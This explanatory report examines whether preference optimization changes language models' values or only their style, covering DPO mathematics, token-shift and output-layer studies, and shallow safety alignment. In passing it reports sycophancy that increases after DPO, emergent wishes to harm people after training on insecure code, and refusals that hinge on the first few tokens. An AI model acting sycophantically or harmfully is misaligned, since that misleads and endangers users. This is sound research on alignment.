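# Does preference optimization of already-aligned language models change their values or only their style?

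## What preference optimization does, and how a change of values would differ from a change of style

Preference optimization trains language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer in each pair is labeled as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen ones and less likely to give answers like the rejected ones. Developers usually apply the method late, to a model that can already hold a conversation, to make it more helpful, less harmful or more pleasant to read.

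Researchers disagree about how deeply preference optimization changes a model. After this training, a model may answer a question about immigration or euthanasia differently. The training may have changed the values that the model's answers express, or it may have changed little more than their tone, length and layout, leaving the positions the same. The second explanation has some initial plausibility because preference training is short compared with the training that precedes it. But short training can have large effects, and the mathematics of the method allows either kind of change.

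### The order of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model prompts with example answers and raise the probability of each answer, token by token. Because the objective depends only on that probability, training promotes everything in the answer at once, including its position on the question, its politeness and its bullet points. Preference optimization usually follows. Lambert, who teaches a course on these methods, describes it as a contrastive method that modifies answers as wholes, whereas SFT often teaches a model to repeat specific sequences of tokens. Some developers add a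 last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards correct answers to tasks that a program can check, such as math problems.

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate models from every stage of this model family's training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model that is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of material such as math and code ("midtraining"), and then on long documents. SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning follow in that order. For the larger of the two reasoning models, the base stages took about 47 days and the three later stages took about nine days in total.

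The training stages overlap. The midtraining data for Olmo 3 deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so its base model has seen a good deal of assistant-like text before SFT starts. Some models also skip stages. Olmo 3 RL-Zero, one branch of the family, goes directly from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Studies of preference optimization start from different checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during or after training. Some start from a base model, some from a model that has had only SFT, and some from a finished assistant that has already had preference training. This report counts the last two as aligned because both behave as assistants, but a result for one may not hold for the other. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant measures the combined effect of all the training stages, so it can't show which stage caused a difference. Isolating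 the effect of preference optimization requires comparing the same model immediately before and after it.

### The DPO loss

In the older method of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect the pairs and then train a separate reward model to score answers. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that combines these two training steps into one with a single loss, the quantity that training minimizes. DPO is the most common form of offline preference training, which uses a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand.

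For a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × ( log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability assigned by the reference model, a frozen copy of the checkpoint from which training started. The first inner logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen answer has become since the start, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. Their difference is the margin. β scales the margin, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one. The loss is small when that probability is close to 1.

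At the first step the two models are identical, so both inner logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.5, σ rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it would also fall to 0.41 if training halved the probability of the chosen answer and cut that of the rejected one to an eighth of its initial value. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, observed both probabilities falling in a small model.

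Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Whatever the two answers have in common therefore roughly cancels, which doesn't happen in SFT. For example, if both answers favor a carbon tax but only one uses a bulleted list, the pair provides plenty of information about lists and almost none about carbon taxes. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "value gap" for the difference between the stances of the chosen and rejected answers in a dataset.

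### The target behind the loss

DPO derives from an objective that RLHF already used: find the model that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of the same course, solves the problem in a few lines. Divide everything by β, and write reward/β as the logarithm of exp(reward/β). The objective then turns into a single KL divergence, with a minus sign and a constant, between the model and a particular distribution, namely the reference distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible model is therefore that distribution:

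π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where r(x,y) is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

DPO solves the same equation for the reward, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the probability that one answer beats another is σ of the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving the DPO loss. DPO needs no separate reward model because the ratio between the trained model and its reference serves as the reward.

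β determines how much the reward counts against the starting point. A large β keeps the model near the reference, and a small one lets the reward dominate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the equation as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, they point out, the optimum would collapse onto the single answer with the highest reward. Their reading also keeps apart two things that can go wrong. The target distribution may fail to capture what people wanted, or training may fail to reach the target. The example below concerns the target alone, and real training only approximates it.

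### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its center, and the reference model can give only four answers: a formal and a casual one supporting the ban, and a formal and a casual one opposing it. If β is 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by e², about 7.4, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Answer | Reference model | After a reward of 1 for formality | After a reward of 1 for opposition |
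|---|---|---|---|
| Support, formal | 0.300 | 0.528 | 0.084 |
| Support, casual | 0.300 | 0.072 | 0.084 |
| Oppose, formal | 0.200 | 0.352 | 0.416 |
| Oppose, casual | 0.200 | 0.048 | 0.416 |
| All support | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.169 |
| All formal | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.500 |

The reward for formality raises the probability of a formal answer from 0.50 to about 0.88 and leaves support at 0.60. The same reward for opposition cuts support to about 0.17 and leaves formality at 0.50. The first reward changes only style and the second changes only position, but the same formula produces both changes. With β = 2, the reward for opposition would have lowered support only to 0.48, while with β = 0.1 it would have lowered support to almost zero.

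In this ideal case, preference optimization only reweights answers that the reference model could already give. Reweighting can still change more than style, although writers sometimes cite it as a reason to think the change is superficial. A model that used to back the ban three times in five and now opposes it five times in six has changed its expressed position by any ordinary standard, even if it has not produced one new sentence. The KL divergence from the reference model does not distinguish the two cases either, since it is about 0.33 for the style change and 0.39 for the change of position.

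In theory, preference optimization can make a very rare answer the most likely one. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1, an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand times ends up with 96 percent of the probability. Only an answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero can't be made more likely. Actual training is more limited. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that a behavior with too little probability after SFT is almost impossible to teach later without broad damage to the model, and in their experiments they first added the behaviors to the SFT data. The starting checkpoint therefore constrains the result, but much less than the word "reweighting" suggests.

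Formality and position are independent in this example, but not in real models. If the totals stay the same but the supporting responses are mostly formal, the shares could be 0.40 for support-formal, 0.20 for support-casual, 0.10 for oppose-formal and 0.30 for oppose-casual. Rewarding only formality now raises support from 0.60 to 0.75.

Bhalla and colleagues split the ideal solution into one term per concept, which requires them to assume that the rewarded behaviors are statistically independent. They use the split to show that the reward, being a single number, doesn't specify which of the features correlated with it people wanted. Preference data seldom resolves this ambiguity. In one part of the Olmo 3 data, the chosen answers come from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model, and two such answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone and opinion all at once.

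The formula also doesn't describe how training on one topic affects answers on another, and this gap matters more for the question of values. The formula applies to each prompt separately. For the question about cars, it gives the ideal probabilities of the answers, given a reward for each. But a dataset covers only some prompts, and all prompts share the same network weights, so training on one topic can affect answers on another in ways that depend on the network.

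*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one account of how such carry-over might work. It proposes that a pretrained model has learned to simulate many characters, and that later training shifts probability among different versions of the assistant character. Training on an example answer raises the probability of the versions likely to have given it. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code have then expressed a wish to harm people, and why a model trained to use archaic bird names may state that the United States has 38 states. Both cases involve training on example answers, without preference pairs, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. If it is even partly right, though, training may reweight whole characters, including their values.

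### Values and style

Here, an expressed value is a pattern of behavior in which a model's answers regularly favor certain considerations or positions. In *Values in the Wild*, a study of several hundred thousand conversations with Claude, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) similarly count any normative consideration that appears to shape a response as a value, and they make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. For example, if a user complains about a role at work that doesn't suit them, advice to reshape the role expresses personal agency, while advice to treat it as a chance to learn new skills expresses professional growth. Bhatia and colleagues look at positions instead, and classify answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

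What a model's answers treat as important can really change even when its position stays the same. For example, a model might oppose the ban on cars for the sake of personal freedom, then shift to opposing it for the sake of shopkeepers.

Style means features such as length, tone and formatting, which can vary while an answer's position and content stay the same. In practice, a feature counts as style if an editor could remove it without changing what the answer recommends or why. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) makes a similar distinction between deep values and shallow preferences.

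The line between values and style is not sharp, and some published measurements cover both. Huang and colleagues found that the most common values in Claude's answers included professionalism (22.9 percent of the subjective conversations), clarity (16.6 percent) and thoroughness (14.3 percent). A professional tone and a clear layout are style by the definition given here. Thoroughness could be either, depending on whether the extra length adds new considerations. Neutrality is also hard to classify. Moving from "yes" to a survey of both sides may look like a change of manner, but it counts here as a change of position because the reader no longer receives a recommendation.

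### Four tests

A before-and-after comparison can look for four kinds of evidence that a change goes beyond style:

1. Position: do the answers favor something different?
2. Transfer: does the change reach topics that the training data did not cover?
3. Pressure: does the change hold when someone argues or instructs against it?
4. Representation: do the model's internal activations change?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in language models and used much the same criteria as the last three to measure how deeply the models adopted them. Facts are easier to work with than values because it is clear which answer was planted.

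The position test is the most direct. If the share of supporting answers falls from 0.60 to 0.17, an expressed value has changed, at least on that question, while a change in formality alone does not affect the result. But the result depends on how one asks. *STONIC* (2026) ranked the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values through four measurement interfaces. Self-direction came first in two of them, conformity in another and benevolence in the last. Conformity also came ninth in one ranking, and only power stayed near the bottom in all four. The leading values also changed with the set of questions. A study can still compare two checkpoints if it uses the same interface for both, but its conclusion then applies only to that interface.

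The values a model states can also differ from the values it acts on. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) measures both. For a given scenario, a model first rates whether advice to the user should encourage or discourage each of Schwartz's values, then writes the advice. Training could change the ratings without changing the advice, or the reverse, so a questionnaire alone is weak evidence about whether a model's values have changed.

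A good way to test transfer is to follow Slocum and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents claiming that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The false temperature appeared in tasks like these, whereas facts inserted by editing particular components of the network mostly failed to spread. A similar test for values would train a model on preference pairs about immigration and then ask it about housing. A change in its answers about housing would indicate that training had altered something more general than a stock of answers, but that could still be style, since a formal tone learned on one topic may well appear on every other. No change would also be ambiguous, because a firm position on immigration need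 not imply anything about housing.

Challenging a model's position shows whether the model drops it at the first objection or keeps it. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and had a second model argue against the planted fact for four turns. The models mostly kept facts learned from documents but often abandoned facts supplied only in the prompt. The kind of challenge also mattered, since a model that used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems could still identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it.

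A second difficulty is particular to preference training, which can itself teach a model to give way to the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after its DPO stage, and that the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. A model that abandons a position more readily after preference training may therefore have become more inclined to agree about everything. And a model that argues the other side on request may just be following an instruction, which is little evidence of the position it would take unprompted.

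The representation test examines a model's internal activations. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to find out what information can be read from them. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of them active at once, which researchers can often interpret. Either tool may show that two checkpoints process a question differently even when their answers look alike. According to Marks and colleagues, autoencoders trained on a model before post-training typically still work on it afterwards, which fits their view that post-training selects among characters without rebuilding the model's concepts. On that view, a model could change its values and keep its features, so finding the same features in both checkpoints would not show that their values are the same.

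A difference between two checkpoints' representations also needs careful interpretation, because representations can change without any training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) shows that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual later, and that adding the same direction to the activations can have very different effects at different points. Two checkpoints can therefore be compared only at the same position in the same text.

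None of the four tests directly measures belief, or whatever in a model would correspond to holding a value. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why behavior is a weaker guide to belief in language models than in people. Bets can reveal what a person believes, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about them. They propose looking for internal representations of truth that meet four requirements: they should track what is true (accuracy), fit together logically (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and help determine the model's output (use). A probe can easily fall short on use, because it may detect in the activations whether an answer favors immigration even though the model doesn't use that signal to choose its words. The requirements were written for beliefs about facts. A version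 for values would need to replace accuracy, since there is no agreed list of correct values to score a probe against.

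## Comparing the next-token choices of base and aligned models

Much of the case for "only style" goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. For example, a base model can continue a question as a forum thread, an exam paper or a helpful reply. On this view, alignment makes the model settle on the helpful reply and adds very little else.

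Values are neither knowledge nor capabilities, and Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they belong to the format. A base model has been trained on arguments for and against immigration and can write either kind. If alignment made it settle on the arguments against, its expressed values would change, but the hypothesis would still hold because the model would have learned no new facts or skills.

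### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from online communities: 400 from the question site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but uniform answers, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or written in the first person, and they wrote their own in the tone of a helpful assistant. The resulting model, LIMA, had SFT but no preference training.

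Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from the spring of 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which started from the same base model but had 52,000 training examples.

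This is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to start acting as an assistant, but much weaker evidence about values. The crowd workers chose the better answer, and nobody recorded what position the answers took. The thousand training answers also shared a style by design but were otherwise unrelated, so they could mainly teach style. A small dataset doesn't imply a small change, since a thousand answers that all opposed immigration might well have taught the model that view just as easily.

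Safety was the part of the experiment closest to values. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers wrote answers that partly or fully refused them. After training, LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent.

### Replaying an answer through the base model

LIMA's success supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because it shows how little data alignment needs and not what the data changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change itself, by comparing the next-token choices of a base model and an aligned model on the same text. Their method has four steps:

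1. The aligned model answers a prompt, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. The base model reads the prompt and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. This step is repeated at each position in the answer.
3. The researchers look up where the aligned model's token ranks in the base model's list.
4. They label the position "unshifted" if the token ranks first, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower.

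Lin and colleagues applied this method to three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat, Llama-2 and Vicuna, and Mistral and Mistral-Instruct. In Llama-2-chat's answers to 1,000 prompts, 77.7 percent of the positions were unshifted and 14.5 percent were marginal, leaving 7.8 percent shifted. For the three pairs together, they put the shifted share at 5 to 7 percent in one passage and 5 to 8 percent in another. Only the second range includes the Llama-2-chat figure.

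Most tokens at shifted positions were typical of an assistant's style. "Thank" and "Hello" open an answer, "Here" and "1" start a list, and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", introduces a closing reminder. "However", "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog" appear in warnings and refusals. Factual content tended to appear at unshifted positions. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, Llama-2-chat named the Chihuahua and gave its size. The base model would have chosen most of the same informative words, and it could produce the answer by itself once given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

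The two models also differed less as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked, on average, among the base model's top five. Late in the answer, the base model's probability for that choice could be close to 1.

Part of this convergence comes from the method. At every position, the base model is given the text the aligned model has already written, and base models are very good at continuing a text consistently. If an answer opens by rejecting a proposal, the base model will assign high probability to reasons for rejecting it, whatever it would have written given only the question. Agreement at later positions therefore shows that the base model can continue the aligned model's answer, but not that it would have given a similar answer on its own.

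Lin and colleagues also counted refusals and safety warnings as style, which fits poorly with the definition used here. Deleting "Thank you for asking!" would not change what an answer recommends, but deleting "I cannot help with that" would. A refusal is a decision about what to do for the user, even though it seems to depend heavily on the first few words of the answer.

### Prompting in place of training

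If alignment mostly gives a model a style, a prompt might do the same. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that puts the same 1,011-token prompt before every question to a base model. The prompt contains general instructions and three sample questions answered in the style of an assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety.

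With this prompt, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral-Instruct. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its chat version. The smaller Llama-2 base model rose from 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template to 4.33 with this prompt, still below its chat version's 4.47. The prompt didn't change any weights, so the base models must already have had the abilities behind the higher scores.

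However, the prompt conveyed values as well as style. It instructed the model to be honest and to avoid racist, sexist and dangerous content, and it allowed the model to decline some controversial topics. In one of the three sample answers, the assistant declined to help torture a friend who had stolen money, and suggested counseling or the police. The safety score of the smaller Llama-2 rose from 1.57 with the bare template to 4.29 with this prompt, and to 4.97 with a version that had eight samples, including another on safety. A short text that states values can evidently make a base model express them, but the ease of inducing those values doesn't make them a matter of style.

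### Which of the models had preference training

Of the three aligned models that Lin and colleagues compared with their base models, only Llama-2-chat had undergone preference optimization. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct went through SFT alone, so their pairs provide no evidence about its effects. The Llama-2 pair provides little, because Llama-2-chat went through both SFT and RLHF, and the 7.8 percent of positions that shifted reflect the combined effect of the two stages. RLHF might account for almost none of these shifts or for most of them.

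Vicuna and Llama-2-chat share a base model but had different SFT data, so a difference between their shares of shifted positions could come from the data as easily as from RLHF. The similar results across the three pairs suggest that a low share is common after alignment with or without RLHF. They don't show whether further training on preference pairs changes the values of a model that already behaves as an assistant.

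### What a count of tokens leaves out

Even with the right pair of checkpoints, a low share of shifted positions would be weak evidence about values. Suppose that a model answering the previous section's question about banning cars from a city center starts with "Yes" 60 percent of the time and "No" 40 percent, and that preference training then cuts "Yes" to 17 percent. The trained model's most probable answer now begins with "No", which ranked second before training, so the position counts as marginal. The rest of the answer argues against the ban, but the earlier model would probably do the same after starting with "No". The analysis could therefore find no shifted positions in an answer that reverses the model's view.

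Comparing ranks can completely miss a change in a model's answers. Suppose training cuts the probability of "Yes" from 95 percent to 55. "Yes" is still the first choice of both models, so the position counts as unshifted. But in ordinary use a chatbot samples its words at random according to their probabilities, so 45 percent of the answers would now oppose the ban, up from 5 percent. Conversely, a new greeting, a numbered list and a closing reminder could shift a dozen positions without changing the recommendation.

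Some of the common shifted tokens are also ambiguous. "However" may introduce a routine warning or the other side of an argument. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett found that aligned models give longer answers, each covering information that the base model spreads over several. They conclude that this, together with the removal of unhelpful material, largely explains why aligned models' answers seem less diverse. On a contested question, such a change could turn a base model that sometimes says yes and sometimes says no into an assistant that always presents both cases. That is a change of position by the definition adopted earlier, and "However" might be the main visible sign of it.

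### Few tokens, large effects

Experiments with reinforcement learning have since measured how much a small number of token choices can matter. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained on math problems by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. At each position, the team set aside each model's least likely tokens and compared the probabilities of the rest, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of ranks:

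JS = ½ KL(base ‖ M) + ½ KL(trained ‖ M)

M is the average of the two distributions. The result is 0 when the models agree exactly and about 0.69 when they have no likely token in common. The team treated values above 0.1 as high. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible openings and neither is excluded, the two changes in the car example give values of about 0.10 and 0.12, so this measure detects both, including the one that a comparison of ranks misses.

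On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98 percent of token positions for a model trained with SimpleRL, a conservative method, and at more than 83 percent for one trained with DAPO, a less constrained method. By the token-shift study's reasoning, this might suggest that the training had done little.

The team then swapped tokens between the models. In one direction, the base model wrote the solution, and the trained model chose the next token wherever the two diverged strongly. On the 2024 contest, replacing an average of 38 tokens per solution, under 4 percent of the text, raised the base model's accuracy from about 8 percent to above 25 percent, the SimpleRL model's level. In the other direction, about 29 tokens from the base model were enough to bring the SimpleRL model back down to about 8 percent. The DAPO model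 was much stronger, at about 45 percent accuracy, and its gain took more swaps to reproduce (roughly 280 tokens, or 8 percent of the text) or erase (roughly 173 tokens, or 10 percent). Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader, and many seemed interchangeable with the originals, but the solutions still went wrong.

Even at the positions with high divergence, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three in over 90 percent of cases for SimpleRL and over 80 percent for DAPO. Lin and colleagues would have labeled nearly all of these positions unshifted or marginal. The positions they set aside as unimportant may therefore include most of the choices that determine an answer.

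These experiments show that a change to only a few tokens isn't necessarily a small change. But they concern math and a different kind of training, so they don't show that DPO changes values through a few tokens. Findings about one training method also may not apply to another. When the team fine-tuned the same base model with SFT, the changes were much denser and ran through the whole response. DPO might resemble either method in this respect, or neither.

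### Comparing an SFT checkpoint with its DPO successor

Researchers could test the effect of preference optimization by comparing a model after SFT with the same model after DPO. They would have the DPO model answer contested questions and replay its answers through the SFT model to find where the two models' next-token predictions diverge most. They would then swap tokens at those points and check whether the answers still take the same position. A brief search found no study that does this, or even the replay without the swaps.

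The nearest match is *DPO-Shift* (2025), which compares an SFT model with the same model after preference training, but measures the probability of whole answers. On test data, the likelihoods of the chosen and the rejected answers both fell sharply after DPO. Mouiche and Bahi observed the same pattern in a small model. This shows that DPO can make large changes to an SFT model's probabilities, but not which tokens changed, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A drop of 20 could come from 200 tokens that each lost 0.1, as expected from a general change of style, or from two or three tokens at which the model now strongly prefers a different claim.

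### Retraining only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) used the structure of the network, rather than token counts, to try to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's earlier layers combine information from different parts of a text into a list of numbers, h, that represents the context. The final output layer, the matrix W, only converts h into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues therefore define superficial knowledge as whatever a base model can gain from a new output layer alone.

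To extract it, they added an adjustable matrix ΔW to the base model's last layer, making the scores (W + ΔW)h, and froze all the other layers. They trained ΔW to minimize the KL divergence between the base model's next-token probabilities and the aligned model's. Because the target was the aligned model's own outputs, the base model didn't learn anything from new data. They attributed anything the modified model still couldn't do to deeper changes.

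The table gives their results for Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat in two sizes. The last column, calculated from their scores, is the part of the difference between the base and chat models that the new output layer did not reproduce.

| Test | Size | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math, share correct | 7B | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 | 47% |
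| | 13B | 0.066 | 0.226 | 0.324 | 38% |
| TruthfulQA, share true and informative | 7B | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 6% |
| | 13B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 33% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Harm score (lower is better) | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Across both sizes, the new layer recovered 58 percent of the gain in math, all of the gain in safety, and 78 percent of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of alignment but not all of it.

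One of their math problems illustrates the remainder. The task is to find the total cost of three orders of pastries, at $204, $160 and $330. With the new output layer, the base model laid out the same steps as the chat model but got a total of $894, while the chat model got the correct total, $694. When the base model was given the chat model's solution, it would have chosen an 8 where the chat model wrote the 6. The new output layer gave the base model the chat model's step-by-step layout but not the correct sum.

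The safety result is the most relevant to values, and calling it "superficial" could mislead. A model that used to comply with harmful requests and now declines them has changed what it prioritizes, at least in its behavior. Chen and colleagues found that this change can be made entirely in the output layer. In principle, an opinion could be changed the same way. If h already encodes that the user is asking about a ban on cars, a new output layer can raise the score of "No" and lower that of "Yes". Chen and colleagues' test locates a change within the network, but a change in the last layer can affect what an answer recommends as well as how it sounds.

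Chen and colleagues also tried the LIMA approach on the same Llama-2 base models, which made them less safe. The 7-billion-parameter model's toxicity score rose from 0.77 to 0.86 and its harm score from 3.84 to 4.63. The thousand examples taught the models the format of an assistant but not the refusals of Llama-2-chat. Perhaps a model that has learned to answer questions properly also answers harmful ones properly. But this study too compares base models with a chat model that had both SFT and RLHF, so we can't tell how much of the change came from preference training.

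### The shortest program that does the job

Researchers have called alignment superficial for three reasons: it needs few examples, it can work by changing few parameters, and a prompt can replace it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that these are three versions of the idea that a pretrained model needs little additional information to do a task well. They measure that information as the length of a computer program.

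In their definition, a task consists of a set of inputs, the possible outputs and a rule for scoring them. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T

The same quantity without the model, C(T_δ), should be very large for a task such as solving math problems, because the program would have to handle language and arithmetic from scratch. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then that, for many such tasks of practical interest, a fairly short program is enough once it can use a pretrained model.

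No method can calculate the shortest length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs and used their lengths as upper limits on it. Some programs contain a prompt, some contain training examples for fine-tuning the model, and some contain a small set of additional weights. The model itself compresses the prompts and examples, so text it already predicts well takes up very little space. Standard software libraries don't count toward the length.

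Some of the programs were tiny. The base models tested, from the Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 families, solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of a set of grade-school math problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2 percent, and most of those bits were the script that runs the model. A program of similar size raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Following precise instructions about format and wording required larger programs, and the best results took a little over a megabyte.

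They also measured what post-training contributes. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best math score. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about one kilobyte made hardly any difference, so post-training had put most of the necessary information into the weights. Part of this effect may simply be due to the post-training data, which for both model families included training examples for the math and instruction tests. The comparison also covers all of post-training, and preference optimization is again only one of several stages.

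The definition is partly a reply to critics. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Raghavendra and colleagues argued in 2024 that if a base model already had the knowledge and capabilities for a task, a few examples should bring it to its best performance. They found that on many tasks the model kept improving with much more fine-tuning, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Lambert has made a similar argument. Under the definition, the amount of information depends on the target score, so a short program may reach a good score even when the best score needs a far longer one. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed half a kilobyte to reach 72.2 percent but about 150 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as much, to reach 78.4 percent.

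This resolves the apparent contradiction, but it is hard to imagine a fine-tuning result that would refute the hypothesis in this form. It claims only that, after pretraining, short programs can score well on many tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not specify how short a program or how high a score would count, because they see no principled place to draw the line. The critics' finding that more training keeps helping still stands. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject Chen and colleagues' output-layer test as a measure of superficiality. On math, retraining the output layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason why only changes in the last layer should count as superficial.

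Mathematics, translation and instruction following all have answers that a program can score, and none of them involves a value. One could extend the definition to values by scoring something else, such as the share of answers that oppose a ban on cars, but the result would probably be trivial. A model that already follows instructions might get a nearly perfect score from the sentence "Oppose every restriction on cars", which is about 30 bytes long. Measured by task complexity, the change would be about as superficial as possible, even though the model had gone from supporting the ban three times in five to almost never supporting it.

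## Safety training and the first words of an answer

The opening words of an answer seem to matter most in refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared aligned models with their base models on harmful requests and found that the two differ mainly in the first few tokens, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. The token-shift analysis in the previous section gave a similar result.

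### Where aligned and base models differ

Aligned models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize," and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7 percent with "I am unable."

Qi and colleagues then gave the corresponding base models the opening words of a refusal. Without an opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, and the Gemma base model to 85.4 percent. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. The base models could evidently already complete a refusal, and they nearly always did when given its opening.

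The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest, given that token. Training can therefore make the whole answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of the first token.

To see whether real models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured the per-token KL divergence. For a prompt x and an answer y, its value at position t is

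KL_t = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<t) × log( π_aligned(v | x, y_<t) / π_base(v | x, y_<t) )

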